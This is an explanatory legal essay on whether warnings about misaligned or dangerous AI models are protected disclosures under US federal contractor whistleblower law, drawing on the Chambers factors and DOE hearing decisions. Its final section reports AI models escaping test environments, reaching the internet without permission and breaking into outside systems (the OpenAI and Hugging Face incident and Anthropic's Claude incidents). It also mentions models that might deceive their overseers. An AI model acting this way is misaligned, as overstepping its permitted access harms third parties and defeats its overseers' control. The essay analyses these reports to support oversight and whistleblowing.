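# Do warnings about AI misalignment or misuse count as protected disclosures under US contractor whistleblower law?

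## What is a protected disclosure, and which laws cover people who do AI work for the US government?

US federal law forbids certain employers from punishing staff who report wrongdoing or danger. A report is a protected disclosure only if its content, recipient and basis meet the conditions in the relevant statute or regulation. The categories of acceptable content, which do not mention artificial intelligence, are a violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross mismanagement, gross waste of money, and an abuse of authority.

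Suppose a researcher at a national laboratory tests an AI model, concludes that it is unsafe, and tells the federal official who oversees the laboratory's contract. A month later the laboratory dismisses her, and she complains of retaliation. Whoever hears the case may eventually have to determine why the laboratory dismissed her, but must first decide whether "this model is unsafe" fits any category on the list of protected disclosures. If it does not, she loses, even if her managers admit that they dismissed her for speaking up.

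### AI work at the Energy Department

Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's (DOE) seventeen national laboratories. The preamble to the department's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) explains that contractor employees far outnumber the department's own, but the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA), the main law for government whistleblowers, protects only federal employees. The department therefore set up its own whistleblower protections for contractor employees in 1992, which are now in 10 CFR Part 708.

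These laboratories now work closely with the companies that build the most capable AI models. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes as a DOE-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The following month the department signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to FedScoop. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that eleven partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October 2026, including $200 million from OpenAI. The mission's first-year portfolio contains 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's 9 October fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of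 American Science* (2026), which also announced four laboratory-led testbeds that will combine AI with robots and automated laboratory equipment.

Whether a whistleblower law covers someone who does AI work with the government depends on the legal relationship between their employer and the government, and a memorandum of understanding creates only a weak one. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that some of the 24 signatories already had active projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information. An engineer whose company has signed a memorandum and donated computing time, but holds no federal contract, subcontract or grant, probably has no claim under the contractor laws. She could have one if the company shares in a federal grant. This is realistic, since Wilkinson found more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profit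 bodies in the mission's first 278 team awards.

For people with a tie to the government, coverage generally depends on their employer. The WPA covers civil servants at DOE headquarters. 41 U.S.C. 4712 (Section 4712), the general statute for people outside the civil service, covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees. Both Section 4712 and Part 708 cover researchers on the staff of a contractor-run laboratory. A university team with a Genesis grant will usually have only Section 4712, because Part 708 applies only to sellers of goods or services whose work relates directly to activities at a DOE site. A parallel statute with similar categories, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers staff of defence and NASA contractors.

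Intelligence work is the large gap in coverage. Section 4712 does not apply to the intelligence agencies, and it does not protect reports by their contractors' staff about the agencies' activities or about anything the staff discovered while working for them.

### The three texts side by side

The quotations for the two contractor laws in this table come from the U.S. Code and the government's online edition of the regulation, the eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2026). Those for the WPA come from 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8).

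| | Section 4712 | Part 708 | WPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of law | "a violation of law, rule, or regulation related to a Federal contract" or grant | "a substantial violation of a law, rule, or regulation" | "any violation of any law, rule, or regulation" |
| Danger | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | "a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety" | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" |
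| Mismanagement | "gross mismanagement of a Federal contract or grant" | "gross mismanagement" | "gross mismanagement" |
| Waste | "a gross waste of Federal funds" | "gross waste of funds" | "a gross waste of funds" |
| Abuse of authority | "an abuse of authority relating to a Federal contract or grant" | "abuse of authority" | "an abuse of authority" |
| Fraud | No separate category | "fraud" | No separate category |
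| Who decides | Agency head, after an inspector general's investigation; then a federal court | DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) | Mostly the Merit Systems Protection Board |

The small differences between the rows matter. For violations of law, the WPA's wording sets no minimum size and requires no link to a contract. Section 4712 also sets no minimum size, but the violation must relate to a federal contract or grant. Part 708 requires no contract link, but the violation must be "substantial". The contract link is easy to show inside a national laboratory, because almost everything there happens under the contract to run the lab. It is harder to show at a commercial AI company with one federal contract and thousands of private customers. If that company breaks a privacy law in a consumer product that no agency buys, an employee who reports it will struggle to fit Section 4712's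 category for violations.

Section 4712 requires mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations to relate to a federal contract or grant, and waste to involve federal money, but it sets no such requirement for dangers. Read literally, it covers an employee of a federal contractor who reports a danger from a model that the company sells only to private customers. A court could still decide that Congress meant to require some connection with federal work, because every other category in the list requires one. The text at least leaves room for the literal reading, which may be the statute's most useful feature for staff at AI companies.

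Only Part 708 also covers danger to employees. This fits AI better than it did a few years ago, when a model's output was text on a screen. In the robotics testbeds, a model that sends a wrong instruction to a robot arm threatens the technicians in the room long before it threatens the public.

Of the three laws, only Section 4712 defines abuse of authority. It covers an "arbitrary and capricious" exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with the successful performance of a contract or grant. None of the three defines gross mismanagement, but in practice it means a management act or omission so seriously wrong that reasonable people would not debate it. Part 708 lists fraud separately, whereas under the other two laws a person who reports fraud would normally present it as a violation of law.

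Part 708 also protects a laboratory employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a federal health or safety law, or that gives her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself, colleagues or the public. To be protected, she must first have asked the employer to correct the problem and been refused, and she must report the matter, with her reasons, within 30 days of declining to take part.

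A laboratory researcher with a claim under both contractor laws may limit her options under one by filing under the other first. Under Part 708, she has 90 days to file a complaint from the time she learned, or should have learned, of the retaliation. Under Section 4712, she has three years from the retaliation itself. If she pursues Section 4712 first, she cannot use Part 708 on the same facts unless the inspector general looks into the complaint briefly and decides not to pursue it. If she starts with Part 708, an inspector general need not investigate a later Section 4712 complaint that the Part 708 proceeding has already addressed.

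In return, Section 4712 offers a jury trial. If the agency head denies relief, or has issued no order 210 days after the complaint, she may sue in a federal district court, which considers the case from the beginning. No employment agreement can waive these rights. The laboratory also cannot defend itself on the grounds that a federal official asked it to remove her, unless the official had the authority to give such an order and left the laboratory no discretion.

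Part 708 is also the less secure of the two contractor laws, because the department can undo its own rule. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule dated 29 May, would have made Part 708 expire on 13 July 2027 unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. Another group of regulations, including those on classified information, would have had five years instead of one because, the department said, they protect its people, facilities and information. Commenters objected, and the department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it was to take effect. An identical proposal was still pending then, with no date for a decision, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's client note *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Part 708's categories of protected disclosure were unchanged in the eCFR (2026) text of 6 August. If Part 708 lapsed,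 laboratory staff would keep the protection of Section 4712, which only Congress can repeal, but would lose the category of danger to employees, the right to refuse dangerous work and the hearing before OHA.

Section 4712 and Part 708 also list who may receive a report. The WPA instead protects a disclosure to anyone, including the press, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits its release. None of the three gives a general right to disclose classified information.

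### Reasonable belief

Both contractor laws and the WPA protect information that the employee "reasonably believes" shows one of the listed problems, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The accepted test for reasonable belief comes from *Lachance v. White*, a 1999 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, and Congress wrote that test into the WPA in 2012. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out.

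Suppose an evaluator sees logs suggesting that a model under test has opened a connection to a machine outside the laboratory, and she reports it. An engineer later discovers that a colleague's maintenance script opened the connection. Her report can still qualify, because an observer with the same logs could have drawn the same conclusion. But if the next line of the log named the script and she never scrolled down, her report might not qualify, because she could readily have found the real cause.

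The evaluator must also reasonably believe that the model's misbehaviour fits a legal category, such as a substantial and specific danger. An observer in her position must be able to reach the same conclusion. Otherwise, her disclosure is not protected, even if she has every technical fact right.

The wording leaves it rather unclear how much expertise the observer has. This matters for AI because someone can know the facts in a transcript of a model's behaviour without knowing what they imply, and specialists disagree about the implications. A complainant could plausibly argue that her training is among the facts known to her. An employer could plausibly reply that the test refers to facts, and that a contested theory about how models behave is not a fact.

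### The order of proof

At a hearing, the employee must first prove that she made a protected disclosure and that it was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. She must prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. A contributing factor need not be the main reason. Under the WPA's rules of proof, which Section 4712 adopts by reference, she can establish that the disclosure was a contributing factor by showing that the manager knew of it and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection.

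If she succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. That standard is much harder to meet than a preponderance of the evidence. In WPA cases, tribunals generally look at how strong the employer's stated reasons were, whether the managers had a motive to retaliate, and how they treated comparable employees who had reported nothing.

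A recent case from the Idaho National Laboratory site illustrates this order. Addam Pack, a safety manager with the subcontractor Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, emailed managers in November 2024 to warn of possible failings in respirator and hearing protection. He could find no records that workers had passed respirator fit tests. He filed a Part 708 complaint in May 2025, and an administrative judge at OHA granted it a year later in the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026).

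Kiewit argued that Pack should have to prove that the company would not have acted "but for" his disclosure, because Part 708 defines retaliation that way. The judge rejected this argument because the regulation's section on proof plainly sets the contributing-factor test, which OHA has used for decades. The "but for" question comes up later, when the employer must prove that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

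The judge did dismiss one of Pack's claims, that Kiewit retaliated by denying him access to noise-sampling reports, because the denial did not affect his pay or the terms of his employment. Pack had not alleged that he needed the reports to do his job. An AI evaluator whose managers block her access to a model's test logs might have a stronger claim, since she may be unable to do her job without them, but she would have to plead and prove that.

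An employee in an AI case must show that they made a protected disclosure before they can argue that it was a contributing factor in their dismissal. An employer with weak reasons for the dismissal therefore has a strong incentive to argue that the disclosure wasn't protected, because the employee bears the burden of proof on that question and the precedents concern respirators, contracts and reactors rather than AI.

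### Why decisions about federal employees matter

Most of the case law on these categories comes from the WPA. Federal employees have litigated phrases such as "gross mismanagement" and "substantial and specific danger" for decades, while there are comparatively few decisions under the contractor laws. Judges in contractor cases have good reasons to borrow from WPA decisions, since the phrases are the same or nearly so and Congress took Section 4712's burdens of proof from the WPA. In 2019, the department described Part 708 as extending protections "similar to those in the Whistleblower Protection Act".

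WPA rulings do not bind OHA or the district courts that try Section 4712 cases, however. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency tribunal, hears most WPA cases, and the Federal Circuit reviews most of the board's decisions. Neither body oversees OHA or those district courts. Appeals from OHA go to its own director and, in extraordinary circumstances, to the Secretary of Energy, while appeals from the district courts go to the court of appeals for their region. A WPA ruling is therefore persuasive to these tribunals only as far as its reasoning is good, and it should carry less weight where the wording of their own rules differs. For instance, a board decision that a small breach of a regulation is enough does little to help a laboratory employee whose rule requires a substantial one.

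### Six sample warnings

AI researchers classify AI hazards in ways that do not match the legal categories. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that people, including officials, use an AI system for harmful or unlawful ends. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as give substantial help with a biological or cyber attack, that could cause serious harm if someone used it. A model can have a dangerous capability while behaving exactly as its developers intended, and a badly misaligned model may be too weak to hurt anyone.

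Six invented warnings span this ground. In each, the person who gives the warning works for a federal contractor and suffers for it.

1. A model under test left its permitted environment and reached outside systems.
2. Tests show that a model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and safeguards are missing.
3. A researcher argues, with no incident to point to, that the next model will probably deceive the people who oversee it.
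4. A contractor misreported the results of safety tests to the agency that paid for them.
5. An agency is using a model for unlawful surveillance.
6. Managers are keeping an AI tool in service after their own tests showed that it fails.

Almost every category in the three texts describes human conduct: breaking a rule, wasting money, abusing power or managing very badly. The warnings about misreported tests, unlawful surveillance and the failing tool fit well because they concern alleged wrongdoing by people. The warnings about the escaped model, the biological weapon and the deceptive successor are mainly about what a machine did or could do. Unless someone's handling of the model was itself unlawful or grossly mismanaged, these three warnings can qualify only under the "substantial and specific danger" category.

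## How have tribunals decided what is a "substantial and specific danger"?

Congress first used the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, the first statute to give federal employees general protection against reprisals for whistleblowing. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to exclude broad complaints. Its report explained that the law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained that the agency was failing to protect the environment.

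Both employees are worried about serious harm, but the engineer has named a machine and said what is wrong with it, so someone else can check. Her example is slightly hard to reconcile with some later case law, because reactor cooling systems rarely fail, but the committee treated her warning as a clear case.

The phrase has hardly changed since. The WPA kept it in 1989. The Department of Energy used it in the first version of Part 708 in 1992, extending it to cover danger to employees, and Congress used it again for Section 4712 in the defence authorisation act for 2013. Reports of danger have faced a strict standard from the beginning, but Part 708 originally had looser standards for some other reports. The Department of Energy's *Initial Agency Decision* (2000) on a pipefitter named Thomas Dwyer reproduces the 1992 text, which covered any violation of law and any "mismanagement". The present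 rule requires a substantial violation or gross mismanagement.

### The Chambers factors

None of these laws defines "substantial" or "specific". Tribunals now use a test from the case of Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the US Park Police in February 2002. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that the force needed more resources. The Interior Department removed her in July 2004, according to the law-firm article *Disclosing Danger to Public Safety*. The charges against her included making public remarks about security and revealing budget deliberations.

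Chambers argued that she had disclosed a danger to the public. In 2006 the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) disagreed. It treated her disclosure as a policy dispute, which could qualify only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among reasonable people". The board had borrowed that test from an earlier case about gross mismanagement. In February 2008 a divided Federal Circuit held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* that this was the wrong test for a report of danger.

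This correction matters because almost any warning of danger is also a criticism of somebody's policy. A road can be dangerous even if reasonable people disagree about how many officers it needs. Congress later wrote a similar distinction into the WPA. Under the amended rule, which the Federal Circuit applied in *Standley v. MSPB* (2017), a communication about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes it reveals one of the listed problems, such as a substantial and specific danger.

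The 2008 decision replaced the board's test with three factors: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how bad the consequences would be. A disclosure does not qualify if the danger could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. Harm likely to occur soon is much stronger evidence of a specific danger than harm in the distant future. Likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, while the consequences help determine whether it is substantial. The court did not say the list was complete or assign weights to the factors.

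The board reconsidered the case and upheld the removal a second time, according to the law-firm note *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief’s Removal*. Chambers appealed again, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, Judge Dyk (2010) reversed the charge about her public remarks, though the court let three other charges stand.

Chambers told a reporter that accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway while it was short of officers, and the court held that the WPA protected this statement, according to The Employment Law Group's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. All three factors support that holding. The accidents were already happening, more would probably follow while patrols stayed thin, and car crashes kill people.

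Another law-firm summary, *court backs prominent whistleblower*, explains that her disclosure of budget deliberations to the same reporter was not protected. A figure in a budget request does not show who is in danger or where, even though police funding is related to public safety.

Chambers won largely because she had mentioned a particular road. The court sent the case back to the board to reconsider the penalty. In January 2011 the board ordered the department to reinstate her within 20 days and pay what it owed her, with interest, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011). The order came more than six years after her removal.

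### Remote dangers and measured ones

*Kulkarni v. MSPB* is a recent example of a danger judged too remote. Between 2013 and 2015, two Department of Veterans Affairs doctors who gave medical opinions on disability claims raised concerns about their supervisor, their colleagues' competence, the department's unsympathetic approach to claims, and possible dangers to public health. The board found the danger they described "too remote and speculative", and in December 2025 the Federal Circuit saw no error in that finding.

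The Kulkarnis lost before getting a hearing. To get one, they had to allege a danger plausibly and with some content, without having to prove it, but the first judge found that some of their allegations merely recited the legal standard. They also pointed out that internal investigators had found misconduct by their supervisor, but this did not help because it was not the misconduct they had reported. The opinion is nonprecedential and gives little detail about the danger, so it is better evidence of how early a vague claim can fail than of what counts as a substantial and specific danger.

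By contrast, an administrative judge found that the WPA protected William Bennett's report of arsenic levels in well water, as an MSPB order recounts. The judge held that Bennett had reasonably asserted either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger, and did not have to choose between them. Arsenic measured in a known well leaves little to speculate about, because one only has to predict its effect on people who drink the water, not a chain of future events.

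### How the Energy Department's judges apply the factors

OHA has adopted the three factors for Part 708 cases. It also excludes "remote dangers, which may or may not occur", a rule it traces to a footnote in the 2010 Chambers opinion. In practice, its judges ask how probable the harm is, and they can be quite demanding. Read literally, the rule would exclude nearly everything, since any danger may or may not lead to harm.

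Jon Sharpe managed electrical safety for UCOR, the company that cleans up the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. In August 2022 he filed a report in the company's safety database about the wiring of Building 3517. Another contractor had changed the power supply, so the building now needed a neutral conductor, a wire that carries current back to its source. Sharpe reported that the existing connection was too thin, did not run to the main breaker panel, and was attached over paint. If a fault occurred, current could flow through the ground and electrocute people standing nearby. UCOR dismissed him in October.

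Administrative judge James Thompson agreed that Sharpe had reasonably reported a substantial violation of the electrical code, but not a substantial and specific danger (*In the Matter of Jon B. Sharpe*, 2024). Although nobody disputed that a fault could kill, Thompson found the likelihood of harm low. Sharpe himself had testified that faults are rare, and a colleague disagreed with his argument that damaged insulation made one more likely here. The building was also unoccupied. Sharpe had noticed a similar problem at a neighbouring building that was in use, but his complaint rested on the empty one.

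Timing also hurt Sharpe's case. He had called the danger "imminent" in meetings, but no one on his team agreed. Thompson also noted that Sharpe had spent weeks reporting options and possible solutions when he could have acted at once. The judge reasoned that someone who really thought a person was about to die would have moved faster. The word "imminent" does not appear in the rule, so by using it Sharpe set himself a harder standard than the law did, and his delay became evidence that he had not met it.

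UCOR won in the end because it proved that it would have dismissed him anyway. But Thompson's treatment of the danger is the most instructive part of the decision, because the case is fairly close to the Senate's reactor example. Sharpe was an expert who had found a particular defect in a particular place. A missing safeguard, whether a reactor's cooling system or a neutral wire, usually hurts people only if something else goes wrong first.

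One can distinguish the two because a reactor accident threatens far more people than a fault at an empty building, and a reactor needs its cooling system all the time. Even so, Thompson did not multiply the probability of harm by its severity, as a safety engineer might. He found the probability low and the consequences extreme, and he decided the case on the low probability. One reason to decide cases this way is that an employee can imagine almost any defect causing a catastrophe, so a test that let severity make up for improbability would exclude very little. But this approach makes the danger category least useful for rare disasters, which are often the ones that only an insider can foresee.

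Curtis Hall's case began with a more ordinary hazard, slippery algae. Hall started work in August 2022 as an instrument technician at a facility on the Hanford site in Washington State, where a contractor stores capsules of radioactive caesium and strontium under water. On his first day at the facility, he noticed the algae where water ran off an outdoor cooler and warned that somebody could fall and be seriously hurt or killed. The contractor dismissed him about two months later.

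*In the Matter of Curtis Hall II* (Thompson, 2025) accepted that someone could slip on wet algae at any time and that a fall could be fatal. Hall still lost because the likelihood of harm was very low. The runoff was easy to see and walk around, orange cones marked the spot, workers swept it regularly, and a safety specialist testified that nobody had slipped. Hall said he had slipped, but the judge did not believe him. An employer's precautions therefore count against the employee's claim, even if they don't fully remove the hazard.

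The algae and the wiring seem to differ little in timing, since nobody could have put a date on either accident. Thompson nonetheless accepted on common sense that a slip could happen, and held that Sharpe had failed to identify when the harm might occur. The difference is probably that a slip needs no intermediate event, whereas the electrocution needed a fault. If so, timing and likelihood overlap heavily, and an employee who can show that harm is likely will rarely lose on timing alone.

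Hall's other warnings sounded much more serious. They failed because he had misunderstood the equipment:

- Technicians had replaced a flow switch near one of the storage pools with a different model and cut its metal paddle to fit. Hall thought that the switch helped to maintain the water level, and that its failure could expose the capsules and cause an explosion. In fact it confirmed that water was flowing towards a radiation detector, which would warn of a slow leak.
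- He believed that colleagues had shut down two of three supply fans, and that losing the third could expose people to contaminated air. The fans had stayed on, and they provided heating and cooling rather than containment. The judge also found that Hall had never actually raised this concern at the time.
- Another flow switch had tripped at 3,911 cubic feet per minute, within the permitted 100 of its 4,000 target but only just. Hall feared that it would drift and let radioactive particles escape. The worst likely result was damage to a heater.

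The detector switch did have a safety function, so Hall was arguably right to care about it, but engineers had specified the cut and the switch had passed its tests. Hall had attended the briefing before the job and had not asked to see the instructions. Thompson held that he could not rely on gaps in his knowledge that he could easily have filled. An employee's belief must be reasonable about every step from the defect to the injury, so one who is right about a component but wrong about what it does may have no protection.

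### Scenarios and observations

Dean Dennis, a computer security officer at a laboratory in Nevada, told his superiors in 2007 that new rules for handling removable classified media did not work, and described how a trusted insider like himself could copy the material unnoticed. The Department of Energy's *Initial Agency Decision* (2009) on his complaint dismissed this scenario as speculation. Dennis admitted that he was talking about what could "potentially" happen, that he had never seen anyone do it, and that he had no technical background.

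Dennis's manager for information security testified that these were legitimate concerns for one security professional to raise with another, but this did not persuade the hearing officer. Part 708 does not protect every useful professional observation, though the result seems harsh because thinking through how an insider might attack is a normal part of preventing theft. Dennis had shown that a breach was possible, but the hearing officer noted that this is true of any secure workplace. She also found that there were checks on people who handled the material.

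Dennis reported an unfamiliar symbol on the screen of his classified computer, which he took for unauthorised tracking software. The security manager looked at it and was also alarmed. Although he was denied relief, the hearing officer held that Part 708 protected this report because Dennis reasonably believed that it revealed a substantial violation of security rules. It did not matter whether anyone had installed such software, or that Dennis may have been worried mainly about his own browsing.

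Thomas Dwyer's complaint did satisfy the danger category. In 1997 he was helping with an asbestos job at Fernald, a former uranium plant in Ohio, when he complained that dust was falling from the rafters. A safety manager testified that the dust had caused no problems, but agreed that a pipefitter who had not seen the monitoring results could reasonably be concerned. The hearing officer found that sufficient, although the employer won on other grounds.

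Dwyer's other complaints failed. He had called some laundry bags a tripping hazard, but workers had a gap of three or four feet to walk through. He had also asked why he was wearing a different type of radiation badge, and the hearing officer found that merely asking conveyed no evidence of danger. But in Addam Pack's case, the Department of Energy judge cited a 2008 OHA decision that a disclosure need not take the form of a declaration, so a question can count if it carries information about a danger.

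The dust ruling is encouraging for employees but probably not very strong authority today. It came eight years before the Chambers factors, when Part 708 still referred to a "good faith" belief, and the hearing officer did not estimate how likely anyone was to fall ill. The plant monitored its air continuously, and workers on the job were to wear respirators. A judge who followed the reasoning in Hall's case might well treat those precautions as decisive.

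A claim can fail because the disclosure describes the danger too vaguely for a judge to assess its likelihood or severity. Dalena Tripplet, who ran emergency-response courses at Hanford, complained about a colleague's hostile behaviour, which she said endangered employees or the public. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Dalena Tripplet* (2024) upheld a ruling that her references to physical illness were too vague to assess, and that stress or discomfort was not enough.

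Sharpe, Dennis and Pack all persuaded OHA that they had made protected disclosures by showing that they reasonably believed rules had been violated. None of them did it by showing a danger. Pack said he could not be certain that a worker had breathed in too much dust, but regulations required records that he could not find, so the judge never had to decide how likely it was that anyone would get lung disease. An employee who can point to a written safety rule therefore avoids most of the argument about probability that she would otherwise have to make.

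### Does the danger have to relate to a federal contract?

Danger is the only category in Section 4712 with no express tie to federal contracts or money. The decisions above do not settle whether that omission matters, because they arose under the WPA and Part 708, where the question does not come up. Any argument about it therefore has to start from the text of Section 4712.

Suppose a company sells one model of oxygen valve to a federal hospital under contract and another model to private hospitals. An employee discovers that the model sold to private hospitals can stick shut, and the company dismisses her for reporting it. She has described a danger to public health, but no federal contract covers that model.

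The company could argue that the words "related to a Federal contract", which follow violation of law at the end of the list in Section 4712, apply to every item in the list. Courts sometimes read lists that way, but doing so here would make the separate contract wording for mismanagement and abuse of authority redundant. The parallel statute for defence and NASA contractors also weakens this argument. It puts substantial and specific danger in a separate paragraph that does not mention a contract. Congress enacted that arrangement in the same 2013 act as Section 4712, so it would be odd if the category were narrower for civilian contractors.

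The company has a better argument from the statute's complaint procedure, which requires an employee to complain to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved". If the danger is unrelated to any agency's contract, it is unclear which agency that is, or why its inspector general should investigate private valves. The employee can answer that the inspector general investigates the retaliation, and that the employer's contract identifies the agency. She can also say that the other categories protect the government's money and its dealings with contractors, while this one protects the public, who are in equal danger whoever bought the valve.

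On balance, the literal reading is stronger because it gives effect to a difference in wording that Congress wrote into two statutes at once. But an employee would be unwise to depend on it if she can truthfully point to a connection, for instance that the federal hospital's valves share the faulty part.

### The working test

For a report of danger, these authorities lead to five questions, all subject to the reasonable-belief test.

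1. **What is the harm, and who is exposed to it?** She needs to identify a condition, and preferably a place or a group of people. General criticism, unspecified illness and ordinary stress are not enough.
2. **How would the condition cause the harm?** Every step has to be one that an informed observer could accept. Documents she could have read and answers she has already received count as part of what she knew.
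3. **How likely is it?** Accidents that have already happened and measurements of a hazard are the best evidence. Working precautions, an absence of people nearby, and disagreement from qualified colleagues all weigh against her.
4. **When could it happen?** She does not need to give a date or prove that the danger is imminent. Harm that is under way or could occur at any moment is much easier to establish than harm that must wait for another event.
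5. **How bad would it be?** Death or serious injury is clearly substantial. At OHA, however, even a lethal danger is likely to fail if the judge thinks it improbable.

The Federal Circuit left open how to weigh likelihood against severity, and OHA's heavy emphasis on likelihood does not bind a federal court hearing a Section 4712 claim. An employee could cite the Senate's example of the reactor engineer to argue that a specific defect in a critical safeguard is a "substantial and specific danger" even when the disaster it guards against is rare.

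## Would a warning about a misaligned or dangerously capable model meet that test?

The reactor engineer in the Senate's example could identify a cooling system and say what was wrong with it. Someone who warns about an AI model also needs something concrete to cite. The employee who reports that a model escaped can cite the escape, and the employee who reports that a model helps with a biological weapon can cite test results and a missing safeguard. The researcher who expects the next model to deceive its overseers has only an argument. This section assumes that each of them told someone entitled to hear the warning, so that only the danger is in dispute.

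### The model that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were mainly looking for answers to test problems they could not solve. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident possibly the first of its kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

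For a whistleblower, the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in matter more than the break-in itself. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) reach the internet without permission. Axios made these early signs the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not yet understand what the signs meant, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July.

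Suppose someone on a similar team at a federal contractor sends a warning in late May and loses her job for it. At that point the model has left its permitted environment but has damaged nothing outside the company. The reasonable-belief test depends on what she knew in May, so the July break-in cannot make an unprotected report protected. In practice, a judge who knows about the break-in will find it harder to call her fears far-fetched.

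In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) asked almost the same question about an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident. They thought the answer was unclear, mainly because they were unsure which laws cover private-sector staff. Section 4712 does cover a contractor's employee, but she still has to show a substantial and specific danger.

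Her best argument rests on likelihood and timing. OpenAI's model has already got out, and it can do so again tomorrow if nobody has closed the gap. Her warning therefore resembles Teresa Chambers's statement about the parkway, where accidents were already rising. Other developers' models have also got into systems they shouldn't have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

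An employer could answer with figures from the same document. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found those four incidents and nothing else as serious, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of such tests should expect a few incidents.

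The outcome of a case could depend on whether the court considers the chance of harm in a single run, as an employer will prefer, or the chance of harm before anyone fixes the problem, as an employee will prefer. The employee's measure seems closer to the law, since the Chambers court did not ask how likely any one car was to crash. The four Anthropic incidents are still imperfect evidence for the employee, because in each one a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet while their instructions said they were in a simulation. The OpenAI incident is better evidence that a model may get past restrictions that are in place.

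The employer has a stronger argument on severity. The break-in compromised some of Hugging Face's private data and caused the company a great deal of trouble, but OpenAI reported no injuries, and all three laws require a danger to public health or safety. A model would have to reach a different kind of system, such as a hospital's or a power company's, before anyone got hurt. Jon Sharpe's warning about electrical wiring failed largely because the danger similarly depended on another event, since somebody could be electrocuted only if a fault occurred.

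She could respond that OpenAI's models chose their targets for the answers they might hold, regardless of who depended on those targets, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions no human directed. This helps, but it describes a general capability, and her case would be much stronger if she could say which systems her own employer's model can reach.

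Because the sample warning leaves "outside systems" unexplained, I think the claim is arguable but not strong. Likelihood and timing favour the employee, but the warning includes no link to injury, which helps the employer. The claim would be good if the model had reached a network that controls medical equipment, or a robot in a laboratory where people work. It would be weaker if the employer had already acted. After July, OpenAI moved to more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. A judge who reasoned as Thompson did about the orange cones around Curtis Hall's algae would count similar precautions against a later report.

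The employee does not have to prove why the model acted as it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A report that the model got out, stating which part of the test system it went through and what it had access to, can qualify under either explanation. Adding a theory of the model's motives gives the employer one more claim to dispute.

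### When the harm is to national security

Suppose the same employee reports that thieves could easily copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. If a foreign government steals them, the United States may lose a military or commercial advantage, but it is hard to name anyone whose health or safety is at risk. The danger category in Section 4712, Part 708 and the WPA does not mention national security.

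The employee could argue that "public safety" naturally includes safety from foreign attack. The employer could reply that people who draft whistleblower laws treat the two as different. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), the 2025 bill for AI workers, lists danger to "public safety, public health, or national security" and has a separate category for security lapses that might let someone steal a model, according to an article on the bill by Gantt, a Harvard law student. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), also lists public safety and national security separately. An unpassed bill is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1978 or 2013. But the employer probably doesn't need the bill, because losing a technological lead is not a health or safety problem in any ordinary sense.

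A danger to people can meet the test even when it arises in a military setting. In *Johnston v. MSPB* (2008), the Federal Circuit let an employee proceed with a claim that she had disclosed such a danger in the transport of nuclear weapons. She had objected to a plan to hand safety management to staff without the right education and experience.

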